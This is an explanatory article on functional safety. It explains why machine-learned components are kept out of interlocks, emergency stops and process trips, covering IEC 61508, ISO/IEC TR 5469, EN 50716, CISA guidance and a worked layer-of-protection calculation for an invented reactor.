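# Keeping machine-learned components out of safety interlocks and emergency stops

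## Interlocks, emergency stops and learned components: the basic terms

Industrial plants and machines have protective functions that stop them when conditions become unsafe. For example, a valve may cut off the feed when pressure gets too high, or a saw may stop when someone opens its guard. Engineers usually keep machine-learned software out of these functions, even at sites where such software controls the process.

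In a hypothetical chemical reactor, for example, a neural network trained on the plant's past records sets the feed rate and the flow of cooling water through the jacket. The reactor also has a second pressure transmitter, which is not connected to the network and sends its signal to a separate safety controller. The controller's only rule is to close the shutdown valve in the feed line when the pressure exceeds a fixed limit. The valve closes regardless of the feed rate the network has set, and the network cannot reopen it.

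The network, the instruments it reads and the valves it moves belong to the control system, the equipment that runs the process in normal operation. The second transmitter, the safety controller and the shutdown valve make up the safety system, which the process industry calls a safety instrumented system. Together they carry out a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event, in this case the vessel bursting. Because this function acts automatically when a condition is not met, it is also a protective interlock, which process engineers usually call a trip.

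### Sensor, logic, final element

Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), divides such a function into sensor, logic and final element. The sensor is the transmitter, which measures the pressure. The logic compares the reading with a limit that engineers label "high high" to distinguish it from the lower "high" limit, which only sounds an alarm. If the reading exceeds the "high high" limit, the logic switches off its output to a solenoid valve, a small electrical valve that controls the air supply to the shutdown valve. The shutdown valve then closes. It is the final element, the device that acts on the process. Machines have the same chain with different parts, for instance a switch on a guard door, a safety relay, and a contactor that cuts power to the motor.

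Every part of the chain has to work, so a reliability figure applies to the whole chain, not just the logic. By Lundteigen's figures, self-tests often catch 80 to 99 per cent of the dangerous faults in a safety controller and 70 to 90 per cent of those in a sensor, but frequently none of those in a shutdown valve. A valve that has seized open goes unnoticed until there is a proof test, the periodic test that reveals hidden failures, or a real rise in pressure, and better logic, learned or otherwise, would not help.

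### The safe state, and why circuits trip when the power fails

The safe state is the condition in which the hazard is under control. Often that means the equipment is stopped and without power, but Lundteigen lists exceptions. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run away. In the invented reactor, the safe state is feed off and cooling on, so a power cut should close the feed valve and leave the cooling valve open.

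Most trip circuits get this behaviour by keeping their outputs energised in normal operation, a design called de-energise-to-trip. Current holds the solenoid in position, the solenoid keeps air on the actuator, and the air holds the feed valve open against a spring. If either the current or the air is lost, the spring closes the valve, so a cut cable or a failed compressor has the same effect as a trip command. Transmitters can follow the same principle by driving their output to zero or outside the valid range when they detect an internal fault, so that the logic can treat the reading as untrustworthy.

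*Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, lists fewer dangerous failure modes and easier verification among the advantages of de-energize-to-trip design. The drawback is false trips, which are shutdowns without a real hazard. Every blown fuse stops production, which Lundteigen treats as a consequence of putting safety ahead of availability. The principle also doesn't suit every function. Worked answers from NTNU contrast the shutdown valve with a red traffic light, which needs power to stop anyone. Fire pumps also need energy because they have to start in an emergency. Such functions need batteries or other stored energy in case the mains fail.

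De-energise-to-trip works because the faults it covers produce a missing or impossible signal. But a neural network by itself, given a reading unlike anything in its training data, still returns a number on time and in range, and nothing about that number shows that it is unreliable.

### Layers of protection

A trip is one of several defences that act in a fixed order as a disturbance grows. Process design comes first. A vessel strong enough for any pressure the reaction could produce needs no overpressure trip. Next, the control system is meant to hold the pressure at its target. If it fails, an alarm sounds and an operator can step in. After that, the safety system trips the process. The last defence before the vessel gives way is a relief device, typically a spring-loaded valve that opens under pressure and vents the contents, often to a flare. Gas detection, firefighting and evacuation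 limit the damage once something has escaped.

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides by a Honeywell safety engineer, gives example figures for a vessel of this kind. The control system holds the vessel at 3 bar. The alarm sounds at 3.5 bar, the trip closes a valve at 3.75 and the relief valve opens at 4.0, all below the 5 bar the vessel can withstand. Goteti assumes that the pressure controller fails once in ten years, that the trip and the relief valve each fail once in a hundred demands (a demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act), and that any release ignites. The expected frequency of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

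The alarm is left out of that product because it sits in the same pressure controller whose failure starts the sequence. Multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the fault that drove the pressure up also disabled the trip, the trip's probability of failure would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the explosion would come once in 1,000 years instead. This is the main argument for keeping a learned controller away from the trip, and it holds however well the controller performs.

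As Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026), analysts credit an ordinary control system with reducing the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten at most, however well it performs, because a larger claim would treat it as equivalent to a safety function. If the control system caused the upset, they give it no credit.

### Process trips, guard interlocks and emergency stops

A process trip monitors a physical quantity such as pressure, temperature or level, and may go years without a demand. A guard interlock on a machine stops the dangerous movement when somebody opens the guard, and prevents a restart while the guard is open. On a busy machine, this can mean many demands in a single shift. The EU's Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex) requires interlocks on movable guards over transmission parts wherever the builder expects frequent access.

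Unlike the other two, an emergency stop depends on a person, who must see the danger, reach the button and press it in time. The regulation therefore allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards, not as a substitute for them. It also requires them to work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

An emergency shutdown system in a process plant has a similar name to an emergency stop, but it acts on the whole site. It closes valves, cuts the main power and removes sources of ignition when someone triggers it by hand or when detectors confirm gas or fire. The Norwegian petroleum rules that Lundteigen quotes require a manual route from the control room to a safe condition, independent of the programmable parts of the system. This keeps all software, including learned components, out of that route.

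Safety functions are easier to separate cleanly from the control system in a process plant than on a machine. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, distinguishes safety functions that are separate from the machine's control system, such as an emergency stop, from those that are part of it, such as preventing an uncontrolled rise in speed. If safety code and ordinary code share a controller, the builder has to show that the ordinary code cannot block or delay the safety code, for example by running them on separate processors.

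### Two kinds of failure

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a spring fatiguing or a relay contact welding shut. Nobody can predict when a given device will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of many devices and reduce the risk with redundant channels and regular tests.

A systematic failure originates in a human error in specification, design, installation or maintenance. Lundteigen's examples include a level transmitter with too short a range and a calibration procedure that a technician applies wrongly. The failure recurs whenever the conditions that expose the error recur. Identical spares do not help, because three transmitters with the wrong range all misread together. Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic.

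### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 grades the required reliability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two numerical bands, one for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average chance that the function fails when it is needed, and one for the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | PFD, for low demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for high or continuous demand |
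|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The PFD applies where demands come once a year or less on average, as with most process trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* describes a SIL 2 function in this mode as one that fails less often than once in every 100 trials. The hourly figure applies where demands come more often, as with most guard interlocks, or where the function works continuously. If a guard switch develops a fault, someone will probably open the guard within hours, long before any proof test, so dangerous situations arise at almost the same rate as faults.

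The two columns give nearly the same limit at one demand a year, although that boundary looks arbitrary and Lundteigen suspects that the choice was a pragmatic one. The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 0.009 a year, since a year has 8,760 hours. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 and one demand a year lets through 0.01 hazardous events a year.

Machine builders may instead use performance levels, from a to e, which are based on the same hourly measure. Levels d and e cover the same bands as SIL 2 and SIL 3, respectively.

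For each SIL, the standard gives working methods as well as a numerical target, because PFD calculations rest mainly on hardware failure rates and capture systematic failures poorly. The methods cover how to write the specification, which programming languages to use, and how to review and test the code. At SIL 3 and 4, for instance, the standard highly recommends systematic checks of the error-prone parts of a language. These methods require a specification to check against and code that a reviewer can read.

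### What a learned component is

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The reactor's neural network is an example. An ordinary controller with a few tuned gains does not count, because an engineer chose its formula and can work out its response to any input. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes how developers prepare data, let a training algorithm adjust the parameters, validate and test the resulting component, and then put it into service.

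Training does not produce a written specification of the component's behaviour. "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" is a complete requirement, and in one of Lundteigen's examples engineers trace it down to a numbered transmitter, input card and channel. By contrast, a trained network's specification is implicit in its training data. A reviewer who opens the network's file finds a large array of numbers, none of which corresponds to any requirement.

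A learned component's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is also uncertain. Myklebust and colleagues warn about data that drifts from the training conditions, outliers, and changes elsewhere in the plant that alter the component's inputs. This uncertainty is especially serious for a safety function, because real demands on it can be rare. If there is one real demand on a trip in ten years, the plant's records contain almost no examples of the situation in which the trip has to work correctly.

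Developers may also retrain a learned component when its performance slips, and the retrained version is in effect a new component with a new set of possible errors. One accepted way to justify a safety device is a long record of trouble-free use, for which the certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. Lundteigen calculates that a thousand units need about 3.4 years to collect those hours, and a software upgrade can make the record invalid. A component retrained every few months would therefore never build up a long enough record.

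Safety engineers once had a similar argument about software. Until the 1980s, trip logic ran on electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. They objected that software was opaque, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that it was too easy to change. Programmable safety controllers are now routine, so today's objections to learned components may not be permanent either. But engineers answered the earlier doubts largely with disciplined specification, restricted languages and code review, which are the methods that work least well on a trained network.

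Plants that keep learned components out of their protective functions gain a trip that an assessor can read, test and quantify, and that still works when a learned controller goes wrong. A less obvious loss is that a fixed pressure limit trips on harmless spikes that would have settled by themselves, and reacts late to dangerous combinations of temperature and composition that don't push the pressure past the limit at first. Lundteigen grants that training might let a safety system cover more situations than its designers first thought of. Whether that possibility justifies the evidence it would require depends on how often conventional trips fail, how often they stop the plant unnecessarily, and what people do to trips that stop it too often.

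## What the safety standards say about learned components

Engineers who keep machine learning out of safety functions usually cite one entry in IEC 61508. Part 3 of the standard covers software, and its Table A.2 rates software architecture techniques at each SIL. Entry 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The current edition, from 2010, makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "NR" (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

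That line is weaker and covers less than its reputation suggests. Other requirements in the same standard, written without artificial intelligence in mind, do far more to keep trained networks out of safety trips.

### The entry on fault correction

The entry is older than modern machine learning. A draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), already contains it with the same four ratings and defines what they mean. A designer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique or uses a "not recommended" one should give the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree to them. A "not recommended" rating therefore doesn't prohibit a technique. At SIL 3, using AI to correct faults calls for the same procedure as leaving out fault detection, which the draft highly recommends at that level.

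The procedure is still demanding. Safety planning comes before the software exists, so a designer can't wait until it is built to justify it. The assessor also needs some basis for agreeing with the justification. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate subsystems based on machine learning in safety-critical applications.

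The words "fault correction" narrow the entry further. The neighbouring entries in the table are techniques a program uses to handle faults while it runs, such as retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation. Suppose that in the invented reactor the trip's pressure transmitter starts to drift, and a neural network estimates the true pressure from temperatures and flows and passes its estimate to the trip logic in place of the reading. The entry applies because the network is correcting a fault. Read literally, entry 5 does not cover a network that reads healthy instruments and decides when to trip, because that network corrects no fault.

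Entry 6, the next line of the table, matters more than entry 5 for some learned components. It covers dynamic reconfiguration, meaning software that rearranges itself in service, and the 1997 draft gives it the same ratings as entry 5. A network that keeps adjusting its weights after installation arguably reconfigures itself in this way, but one with frozen weights does not.

Many readers have nevertheless taken entry 5 as a general rule. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post from early 2018, leaves out the words "fault correction" and reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures*, a 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act, describes IEC 61508 as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures. Its example is AI that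 would cut the carbon emissions of coal-fired power plants. But tuning a boiler for lower emissions is normally a job for the control system, where a table of techniques for safety software does not apply. The misreading can therefore keep learned software out of places where the standard never excluded it.

The misreading is understandable, because someone who searches the software requirements for "artificial intelligence" will find this line, and the term's meaning has changed since 1997. Ladkin observes that people now use it for software based on machine learning. The general reading also matches the usual outcome fairly well, since a learned trip at SIL 2 would have trouble passing assessment anyway, for other reasons.

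Part 7 of IEC 61508, an overview of techniques, is more favorable to AI. Its clause C.3.9 describes the technique that entry 5 rates, and the Analog Devices blog post quotes it as stating that AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". Diverse channels are parallel paths that engineers build differently so that one fault won't disable them all. This sentence is weak support for AI in safety functions, though the blog post treats it as encouraging. Part 7 is informative, so it explains techniques without permitting or requiring any of them. The sentence also describes AI that supports actions in one of several channels, rather than a network solely responsible for the trip.

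### Requirements that a trained model cannot meet as written

The ordinary requirements for safety software are the stronger obstacle. In the 1997 draft, reviewers "shall" verify source code by static methods such as inspection, to check that it conforms to the module's specified design. They must also consider whether the verification team can read the design and whether developers can modify it safely. An array of trained weights can satisfy neither clause. Both clauses use "shall", the standards word for a requirement, while the definition of "not recommended" uses only "should".

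The same draft also has requirements for data, including verification that application data are correct, so classifying the weights as data rather than code would not exempt them. An engineer can check a trip limit against the design pressure of the vessel, but cannot check a single network weight this way because it has no correct value independent of the other weights.

ISO and IEC's joint technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, describes the conflicts in detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Annex A assesses how well each technique in IEC 61508-3 suits AI. It separates elements that don't depend on the application, such as matrix multiplication libraries, from those that do, above all the trained model.

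Traceability is one of the difficult items. Under IEC 61508, engineers are expected to trace each system safety requirement forward to a software requirement, then to the design and the tests. The annex gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians. Someone would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair, before engineers had a complete requirement to trace. But the annex also points to standards for protective sensors, which already break person detection into traceable functions, for instance by requiring that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a stated tolerance. This works whatever the underlying technology. The difficulty therefore depends on the task as well as on the network, and "close the feed valve before the pressure reaches the vessel's limit" is a far easier requirement to write than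 "detect all pedestrians".

IEC 61508-3 calls for a suitable programming language, strong typing and, at the higher safety integrity levels, a restricted subset of the language. TR 5469 finds that these measures, along with coding standards, can be applied to the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. It considers formal verification possible to some degree but "hardly possible for the whole AI system".

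Structural test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, for example the share of statements or branches, and the standard expects more of it as the SIL rises. The code that runs a simple neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, so a single test input can execute every statement. The developer learns almost nothing from that test about how the network behaves on other inputs, because the behaviour depends on the weights rather than the branches. A developer can therefore meet the coverage requirement without achieving its purpose.

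Most of the annex is less discouraging. TR 5469 accepts black-box testing, performance testing, process simulation, interface testing and impact analysis as applicable to AI elements too. It also accepts probabilistic testing, provided that the developer defines a target probability and specifies the test set systematically, taking unintended behaviour into account. Its rejection of stateless design as inappropriate for AI is unconvincing, because a simple feed-forward network with frozen weights keeps no state between readings.

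IEC 61508 excludes a trained model mainly from the work in which people establish correctness by reading. It still allows them to test the model, but it was never designed to rely on testing alone.

### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function and how well existing methods can deal with it, rather than simply allowing or prohibiting it. The report presents the resulting grid as an example, so other classification schemes are possible. The first axis has six usage levels.

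| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can decide automatically | A network that decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network in the safety controller that looks for signs of a sticking valve |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of the pressure trip |
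| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network that optimises feed and cooling, and so changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network that predicts product purity from a one-way copy of the plant data |

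The learned trip is the clearest case, and the diagnostic is less clear. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation can change if the diagnostic is critical to keeping the system safe rather than one minor contributor among many. If the reactor's engineers test the shutdown valve less often because the network monitors it, a seized valve that the network misses stays in place for longer. The safety function's reliability then depends partly on the network, even though the network never trips anything.

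Writing safety code is in one respect the easiest of the three uses of AI connected with the safety function. The language model does not run while the reactor operates, and a reviewer can read, trace and test the code it wrote under the existing requirements. The risk is that reviewers trust the code too readily, or that the same model writes both the code and the tests, so the tests repeat a misunderstanding of the specification and fail to catch it.

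TR 5469's example for level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The reactor's optimiser can do this even though it has no connection to the trip. If it runs the vessel closer to the pressure limit to gain yield, the trip must act more often. With an unchanged PFD, twice as many demands mean twice as many failures to stop.

To reach level D, a component needs, in TR 5469's words, "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". One example of segregation it mentions is a sandbox or hypervisor, software that confines a program to its own share of a computer. That would be enough for the purity predictor, whose output goes to a screen, but not for the optimiser, whose output goes to the valves. The optimiser's designers would also have to control its behaviour, for instance with a limiter, and show that it then cannot raise the demand rate above the figure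 the trip's design depends on. TR 5469's architecture patterns include supervision functions of this kind.

### Technology classes, and what each combination allows

The second axis sorts the technology into three classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is AI that those standards cover only in part, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III is AI for which no such methods are known.

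| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate set of methods known in 2024 | No |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

Class I includes models whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. It can also include learned models if engineers extract the parameters after training and validate them. For example, a straight line fitted to a plant's records to correct a flow reading for temperature is a learned component with two parameters, and an engineer can compare both with the physics of the instrument. An engineer cannot check a deep network's parameters this way, and under TR 5469 its model is expected to fall in class II or III, even though the libraries it runs on are class I.

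Deciding which of those two classes a network belongs to takes some judgement, because the definitions depend on whether somebody can find adequate methods. The same kind of network may be class II in one application and class III in another. If a network takes four instrument readings as inputs, engineers can sample its bounded input range densely and compare the results with a physical model of the reactor. They can't do either for a camera system that looks for people in a busy yard. Developers have an interest in arguing for class II, so an assessor should ask them to produce the additional methods before accepting the label.

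For class II, TR 5469 proposes a way of assembling the missing requirements. It divides building and running an AI system into three stages: acquiring the data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, the developers state which properties they need, break these down into topics, choose methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from them. For the reactor, one property at the data stage might be that the records include fast pressure rises, and one acceptance criterion might be a minimum number of them from each operating mode. The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure organises the evidence but does not set thresholds, such as how many pressure rises are enough.

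A strict reading of the grid puts an optimiser at level C with a class III network in the column with no adequate methods, even though the optimiser is not part of any safety function. The layers-of-protection approach is less restrictive, because it already gives a control system little or no credit and sizes the trip accordingly. A learned controller fits that approach if somebody can defend an upper limit on the demands it places on the trip. This is probably the more useful way to apply level C, because designers only have to prove that the trip can cope with the network's errors, not that the network is correct.

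### Why learning in service is confined to level D

In footnotes to its grid, TR 5469 requires components at levels A1 to C to finish learning before they go into service. Only components at level D may keep learning after that. The main reason is that verification applies only to the tested version. The report's introduction warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from its "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour".

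A second problem is worse for trips than for most software. Training on new observations reinforces what is common, and TR 5469 notes that this can steer a model away from behaviour that is rare but real. Real demands on a trip are rare, so a trip that learned in service would train almost entirely on readings for which the right response was to do nothing. Each uneventful day could make it slightly less likely to act when a real demand came.

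The restriction extends to level C because an optimiser that keeps changing can alter the demand rate after engineers have calculated it. At level D a component may change in almost any way, since no change can affect the safety function. The report's text is slightly less strict than its footnotes. Clause 8.2 advises developers to consider such systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, but does not prohibit them.

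Offline retraining is still possible at every level. The plant collects new data, trains a new version away from the process, tests it and installs it as a modification. Annex A suggests planning for this from the start with a protocol that lists the events that trigger a change and the response to each. The main work of an update is then verifying it again, which for a trip will usually take more work than the training.

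### The third edition of IEC 61508

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication, and it adopts the technology classes. IEC (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence, under the term "software technology class", among the main changes to the scope of Part 1. Voting on Part 1, Part 3 and several other parts closed on 13 November 2026, but the listings still gave no result in early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition stands until IEC publishes the new one.

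The drafts differ on which classes of algorithm the standard covers. The Part 1 scope of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III. The Part 3 scope, which BSI also posted, states that the standard "does apply" to classes I, II and III, without conditions.

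The Part 3 wording looks like the result of unfinished editing. Read literally, it extends the software requirements to networks for which, according to TR 5469, no adequate methods are known. Yet according to the foreword to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, the material on AI is limited to references, in the scope, to external guidance. The drafts also cite different clauses of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes. Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16, while in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines an unrelated term on tool verification. A supplier could still quote the Part 3 sentence to claim that the standard now covers a deep network, and an assessor should check such a claim against the published scope of Part 1.

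A note in the Part 1 draft is also easy to misread. It allows engineers to apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including class III. A chip may therefore come with evidence that its circuits suit SIL 3 functions, but that evidence doesn't show whether the network running on it gives the right answer.

The old entry on fault correction may be removed. TR 5469 reported in 2024 that this entry and the one on dynamic reconfiguration were under review. The 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps the old numbering of techniques and marks deleted ones "Not Used", so row 5 of Table A.2 in the published edition will show whether the entry remains. Removing it would take away the most quoted argument against learned components but change little else, because the requirements on specification, verification and readable design do not depend on it.

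If IEC publishes Part 1 as drafted, the developer of a class II component will have to satisfy both IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, and class III components will have no route to compliance. How difficult the class II route is in practice will depend on what TS 22440 requires. The certification company Nemko describes TS 22440 as a forthcoming document that builds on TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, which a technical report like TR 5469 cannot.

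### Railways: an explicit entry for machine learning

The European railway software standard, EN 50716:2023, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its table of architecture techniques, without restricting the entry to fault correction. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest grade, called basic integrity.

Readers also misunderstood this entry, so the European committee CENELEC drafted a clarifying amendment in April 2026. The draft appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, and national bodies could comment on it until 26 June. It adds no technical requirements. It explains that the table concerns the architecture of functions that run on the railway and does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code. The entry therefore does not prevent an engineer from using a language model to draft code or test cases, though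 the existing requirements for tools still apply. For cloud tools whose models change, the draft says users should record versions and consider keeping local copies, so that the result can be reproduced years later.

The working group considered relaxing the entry but decided against it because mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical railway systems do not yet exist. The draft describes the underlying problem in much the same terms as TR 5469: nobody can trace system requirements into a structure that learns its behaviour, and test coverage is hard to demonstrate because the training data probably do not represent all possible inputs.

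It also separates the parts of a learned function, and process engineers could use the same approach. Building the model and writing the training algorithm are conventional software engineering, and where the function needs a SIL, developers have to follow the standard for both. The platform that runs the trained software also needs software, and the ordinary requirements will probably work for that too. This narrows the unsolved problem to the behaviour learned from the data, which determines when to brake.

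### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Security agencies have been blunter than the standards committees. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems.

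The sentence clearly applies only to large language models, a narrow class of software. These models generate text based on a very large body of training data, and small changes in wording can change their responses. A small network with four pressure and temperature inputs has different weaknesses that are easier to test, and the sentence leaves open whether such a network is acceptable. It also does not prohibit using a language model to draft trip code that people then review, since the model makes no decisions while the plant runs.

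The guidance is most useful to a plant manager for arguing against proposals that the safety standards barely anticipated, such as giving an AI assistant in the control room authority to reset a trip or approve a bypass. Resetting a trip and approving a bypass are safety decisions even if the trip logic contains no AI. On TR 5469's grid, such an assistant would belong no lower than level C because it would affect the safety function at least indirectly.

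### What is binding, and on whom

None of these texts is a law. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article from a technology consultancy, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A supplier may still need to follow IEC 61508, for example to fulfil a customer's contract or to obtain a certificate. Laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation set their own conditions for safety components that use machine learning.

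A company that claims conformity with a standard must follow the requirements in the standard's "normative" text, while the "informative" text explains or advises.

| Text | Standing in December 2026 | Consequence for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3:2010, requirements on specification and verification | Binding on anyone who claims conformity | A trained model cannot satisfy them as written |
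| IEC 61508-3:2010, Table A.2, entry 5 | Normative table of recommendations | Using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4 needs reasons that the assessor accepts |
| IEC 61508-7:2010, C.3.9 | Informative | Gives no permission that an assessor has to respect |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed, not yet published | No basis yet for a claim of conformity |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Informative | A shared vocabulary and a source of methods |
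| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Forthcoming | Would become a condition for class II under the draft of Part 1 |
| EN 50716:2023 | Binding on railway projects that claim conformity | The entry names machine learning explicitly |
| Draft amendment to EN 50716 | Sent out for comment in April 2026 | Clarifies the scope and adds no requirements |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Advice on good practice | No legal duty, but an operator who ignores it should be able to explain why |

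The line between advice and obligation is less clear than it looks in the table. TR 5469 is not binding, but it is the most detailed account ISO and IEC have produced of how AI fits into functional safety, and an assessor judging a designer's reasons will probably start there. After an accident, an investigator can ask why a company disregarded published good practice, even if it had no duty to follow it.

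IEC 61508 is a basic publication from which committees derive standards for particular sectors, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry. According to the draft of the third edition, its requirements apply in such a sector only if the sector's own standard refers to them or includes them. The operator of a real plant like the invented reactor would mainly follow IEC 61511, while the maker of its safety controller would follow IEC 61508. The new technology classes will therefore probably apply to makers of safety equipment first, and to the plants that buy it only when the process industry's committee adopts them.

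## Sizing and building a process shutdown function

How reliable a trip must be depends on how often the plant will need it and on what else could stop the accident. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, engineers work out the required reliability before they design the trip. The calculation below uses the invented reactor. Its figures are also invented, but they are similar in size to those used in real plants.

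### From the hazard to a required PFD

The usual method is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. Lundteigen describes it as a table that specialists fill in at a workshop. They take an accident and its causes from an earlier study of the plant's hazards. For each cause, they enter its frequency and the probability that each protective layer will fail to prevent the accident. Multiplying these numbers gives the frequency of the accident from that cause. The team then adds up the results for all the causes and compares the total with the frequency the company will tolerate.

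The accident at the reactor is a burst vessel, and the company tolerates a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in 200,000 years. To keep the example short, it includes only one cause, a control system failure. A real table would have more rows for other causes, such as a failed cooling pump. For now, a conventional controller runs the reactor, and it fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails once in 100 demands. The high-pressure alarm gets no credit because it is part of the control system.

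Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, which is 200 times too often. The trip has to make up the difference:

required PFD = 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻³

The required PFD lies in the SIL 2 band, but so do some higher PFDs. A trip with a PFD of 9 × 10⁻³ would also count as SIL 2, and the vessel would burst almost twice as often as the company tolerates. If the purchase order asks only for "SIL 2", the company could therefore get a trip that doesn't meet its requirement.

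*Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a conference paper from the method's originators, describes LOPA as an order-of-magnitude approximation that is valid only if analysts follow its rigid rules. The extra digits in this section let readers check the arithmetic and don't make the result more precise.

### The same trip behind a learned controller

Now the neural network takes over the feed and the cooling, and the pressure reaches the trip limit 0.8 times a year. Perhaps the network runs the reactor closer to the limit to gain yield, or perhaps it reacts badly to an unfamiliar feedstock. The rest of the row stays as it was:

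required PFD = 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.8 × 0.01) = 6.25 × 10⁻⁴

The trip must now meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2, although it runs no learned code. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies this kind of indirect effect as usage level C. If the company kept a trip that only just met the old target, the vessel would burst once in 25,000 years on average, an eightfold increase in risk. A safety review could miss this increase if it checked only whether the safety system had changed.

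The company can respond by building a better trip, adding another independent layer, or reducing the number of demands, for example with a limiter on the network's outputs. SIL 3 is expensive because it requires stricter design methods and usually duplicated hardware. A project that expects the network to pay for itself through higher yield should include this expense in the calculation.

### What demand rate can a plant defend?

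The 0.1 for the conventional controller comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which forbids analysts to assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system whose failure starts an accident sequence. That is about one failure in eleven years, which most companies round to one in ten. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, says in a Kenexis podcast that this clause draws the most complaints, and he largely agrees with them. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures a year, which he finds pessimistic.

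Marszal defends the rule anyway. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is also the highest allowed for SIL 1 in a function that works continuously, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a SIL for the control loop and has to design, maintain and test it accordingly. An operator can also switch an ordinary loop to manual without any formal review, leaving it unable to respond to the next upset.

The clause stops analysts from being too optimistic, but it doesn't justify using 0.1 for every controller. That figure is conservative for conventional loops because plants have run many of them and know how they fail. A learned controller relies on the same transmitters and valves, so it is exposed to their failures and can also produce wrong outputs of its own. The reactor's network also adjusts the feed and cooling together, so one bad output can raise the feed and cut the cooling. Marszal describes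 designing the controller as a safety function to get a better figure, but a trained network can't meet the software requirements for that as written.

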